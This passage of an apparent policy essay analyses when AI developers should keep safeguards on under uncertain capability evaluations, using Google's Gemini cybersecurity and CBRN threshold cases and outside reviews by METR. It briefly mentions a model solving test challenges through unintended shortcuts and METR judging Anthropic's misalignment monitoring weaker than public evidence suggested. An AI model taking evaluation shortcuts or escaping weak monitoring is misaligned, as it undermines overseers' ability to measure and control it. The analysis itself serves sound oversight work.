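These follow-up tests can take weeks or months, and in the meantime the developer risks one of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Applying safeguards is a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving them off is a mistake only if it has, so the expected cost is p × M. Safeguards are the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

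p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a crossing was 7.7% after a positive screen and a negative study. That is above the cut-off, so the developer should keep the safeguards on, even though the better of the two tests was negative and the model probably has not crossed the threshold.

Of the 741 imaginary models with that pair of results, 684 had not crossed the threshold and 57 had, so the odds against a crossing are 12 to 1. The developer should therefore remove the safeguards if a miss is less than 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and keep them if it is more than 12 times as bad. The table gives this cutoff for other results, assuming the same tests and a 10% starting chance.

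| Result | Chance of a crossing | Apply safeguards if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Negative screen, no study | 0.7% | 144 times a false alarm |
| Positive screen, negative study | 7.7% | 12 times |
| Negative screen, positive study | 11% | 8.5 times |
| Positive screen, no study yet | 35% | 1.9 times |
| Positive screen, positive study | 90% | 0.11 times |

The ratio needed to justify safeguards depends heavily on the starting chance. After a positive screen and a negative study, it is 132 for a developer who started at 1% and about 3 for one who started at 30%.

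Estimating the cost ratio is much harder than applying the rule. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a missed crossing adds a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster that safeguards would have prevented. The expected loss is $2 billion, so safeguards that cost $50 million are worth having if the chance of a crossing is above 2.5%. If the miss adds only a 0.1% chance of disaster, the cut-off rises to 25%. The probabilities and the cost of the safeguards are invented. Nobody seems able to estimate the added chance to within a factor of ten, so two careful people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a 7.7% chance of a crossing justifies the safeguards.

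The harm counted for a miss should include only what the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent only half the harm, a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, and the model at 7.7% no longer meets it. The cut-off also differs between safeguards. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as unnecessary monitoring but only five times as bad as needlessly cancelling a release. The cut-offs are then 1% for monitoring and 17% for cancelling, so at 7.7% the developer should add the monitoring and go ahead with the release.

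Another study could change the decision. If it is as accurate as the first study and its errors are unrelated to the first study's, a second negative result would cut the chance of a crossing to 1.3%, low enough to justify removing the safeguards at a ratio of 20. A positive result would raise the chance to 59%.

A developer can act as if a model has crossed a threshold without claiming that it has. At a probability of 7.7%, the claim would be wrong 12 times out of 13. A developer should be much more certain, perhaps 95%, before making a public claim, because other people will rely on it. Google partly separates acting from claiming by labelling some models "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and applying safeguards to them. The label would be more useful if it included a probability.

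### Google's cybersecurity alarm

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, but after closer assessment Google concluded that neither had reached the capability threshold. That threshold covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold too.

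The alarm came from 12 hard challenges, each of which tested a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, and still counted them as a precaution.

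Google then used 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack. A model might have to explore a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges from start to finish. Google DeepMind called these results preliminary and concluded from them that the model was still below the capability threshold.

The second set sensibly tested whether separate skills add up to an attack. The high score on the first set also suggests that Google's tools were working. But a model that fails all 13 challenges could still solve up to about 21% of similar ones. A bigger problem is that the threshold concerns help for attackers, who don't need a model to do everything. A model that completed three of the four stages every time would score zero, yet could save a human attacker most of the work. Google argues that AI makes attacks cheaper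 by automating skills fully or partly, so the number of stages completed would have been a more relevant score. Google's conclusion was probably right, but 0 out of 13 is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that this later model was better at cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro and also reached the alert threshold, but remained below the capability threshold after extra tests. Google also tested it in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. The mode did considerably worse once Google accounted for its cost, and the model did not appear more capable even with a large reasoning budget. This makes it less likely that the model stayed below the capability threshold only because its reasoning budget was too small.

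Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that Google gave the model extra cybersecurity tests in May because of the earlier alarms, and again found it below the capability threshold. For other dangers, Google relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Neither card gives scores for the extra tests, so readers can't tell how quickly the models are approaching the threshold.

An alert threshold gives no further warning once models routinely cross it, so Google now has to test each new model against the capability threshold directly. A second alert threshold, based on the whole-attack challenges, would restore some warning. It could be set at completing any two of the 13.

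### When the threshold moves

After a false alarm, Google may also raise the alert threshold. Whether this is justified depends on what the closer assessment showed. In the earlier invented example, the indicative threshold was a score of 80 and the alert threshold was 52. The 28-point margin allowed 18 points for six months of growth and 10 for better elicitation and measurement error. Suppose a model scores 53 and the closer assessment shows only that this model is harmless. The alert threshold should then stay at 52, because later models will improve just as fast. Raising it to 60 would cut the margin to 20 points and leave only 10 for growth, enough for a little over three months. But if the assessment shows that the danger begins at a score of 90, the developer can raise the alert threshold by 10 points, to 62, and keep the same margin.

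People worry that companies will move thresholds because a model has passed them, and Google's changing CBRN results show how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether this has happened. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold. Later analysis convinced Google that it had not. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) was published on 1 August. On 22 September, Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that Google had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold under the new framework.

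Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the newer model was at least as capable, it most likely didn't reach the alarm threshold because the threshold had changed.

Google says the new framework measures expected real-world harm more directly than the old one, which focused mainly on capability. This may well be an improvement, since Active Site's trial gives good reason to doubt that a high written score means a novice can do the laboratory work. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards, so the change may have made little practical difference. But an outsider can't tell how much of the change reflects better science. Google could have made this easier to check by publishing Deep Think's result under the new threshold and Gemini 3 Pro's under the old one.

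Developers can also make their thresholds more cautious. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, supports the new Tracked Capability Levels because they trigger assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe.

The standard for safeguards can also shift. When Google decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, one more release probably adds little risk. This is often true of a single release, but every company can make the same argument about its competitors, so the standard could fall to that of the least careful company.

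### Keeping safeguards on while in doubt

Google kept safeguards in both areas without declaring a crossing in either. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 with enhanced safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. The decision rule supports keeping such precautions in place whenever missing a real crossing would be much worse than a false alarm. They also protect against later improvements in elicitation, and a company that already has working classifiers won't need to spend months building them after a crossing.

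Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies must weigh the benefits their models give defenders, because many cybersecurity skills serve both attack and defence. If a classifier stops a hospital's security team from testing its own network, an attacker may find a flaw before the team does. A false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as lose money, and F should include both losses.

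Developers can reduce the loss from a false alarm by giving verified users more access. OpenAI did this with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. If verification halves the loss, the cut-off in the main example falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, which makes precaution easier to justify.

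The cost also grows with time. Safeguards that cost $5 million a month (an invented figure) would cost $120 million over two years. By the earlier estimate, a 506-person laboratory trial costs about $6.3 million. Even a company that has already installed its safeguards would save money on average by running the trial if there were more than about a 1 in 19 chance that it would show, early in those two years, that the safeguards were unnecessary.

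Another objection is that a label loses its meaning if nearly every model gets it. Four Google models had reached the cybersecurity alert threshold by February 2026. If a developer treats every model with more than a 5% chance of having crossed a threshold as if it had, and most of these models have a chance near 8%, staff may learn to ignore the label before a model actually crosses. Separate labels for "safeguards applied as a precaution" and "crossing established" would mostly solve this.

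The objection that doubt gives a company weak grounds for asking others to act is harder to answer. Anthropic found this with its biology results, and Google says that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. A developer can still ask for measures that match the evidence. An 8% chance of a crossing is enough to ask competitors to install a cheap classifier, and a competitor that refuses would have to dispute either the probability or the cost ratio. But 8% is a poor basis for demanding an industry-wide pause. Somebody would have to establish the crossing first, which is a good reason to continue confirming studies after the safeguards are in place. Companies can share the expense of these studies. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and co-funded a laboratory trial whose preliminary results Google considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

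### Who decides and who can check

The company that wants to release a model usually also decides what conflicting results mean. Google's framework leaves the decision to accept the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. For Gemini 3 Pro, cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold. Google also hired outside testers, whom it did not name, and found their results consistent with its own. Mowshowitz objected that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out.

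Outsiders also need the evidence in time. Fortune reports that Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card three weeks after the model's public release, and that one expert called the card "meager". Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on independent outside testing, which should give critics much more to examine.

Governments may not hear about the hardest cases. Google aims to inform them if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This doesn't cover alarms that Google investigated and dismissed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

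Outside reviewers can check the reasons for a developer's conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the conclusion depends heavily on capability tests and may not hold for the next model.

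METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Access has improved since then, but companies still control parts of it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of a working attack would help attackers. Companies should still let evaluators say whether the redacted evidence made them more or less worried.

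### What to settle in advance

An example safety framework from METR (2025) covers the qualifications and resources of testing teams, independent outside assessors, and updates to published reports. A developer also needs rules for conflicting results. For the invented example in this section, they might read:

- The starting chance of a crossing is 10%. An outside evaluator gives its own estimate, and the higher of the two determines the safeguards.
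- A miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, so safeguards apply above 4.8%. Cancelling the release has its own ratio and cut-off.
- One negative study does not end the safeguards. Two do, if each would catch at least 85% of crossings, wrongly flags no more than 5% of other models, and uses a different method.
- The developer counts refusals, shortcuts and failed runs by rules it wrote before testing.
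- If results still conflict after 90 days, the outside evaluator chooses the next test. The safeguards stay on until it is complete.
- The developer announces a crossing only above 95%. Below that, it publishes its estimate and the reasons for it.
- Anyone who proposes a new alert threshold must show how the last two models score against both the old one and the new one.
- Named people make the decision, and the outside evaluator can publish a dissent on the day of release.
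- A successful attack by a user, a much better elicitation method or a new laboratory trial reopens the verdict.

Some of these numbers will turn out badly wrong. The developer should be free to change them if it records each change and the reason before the next result comes in.
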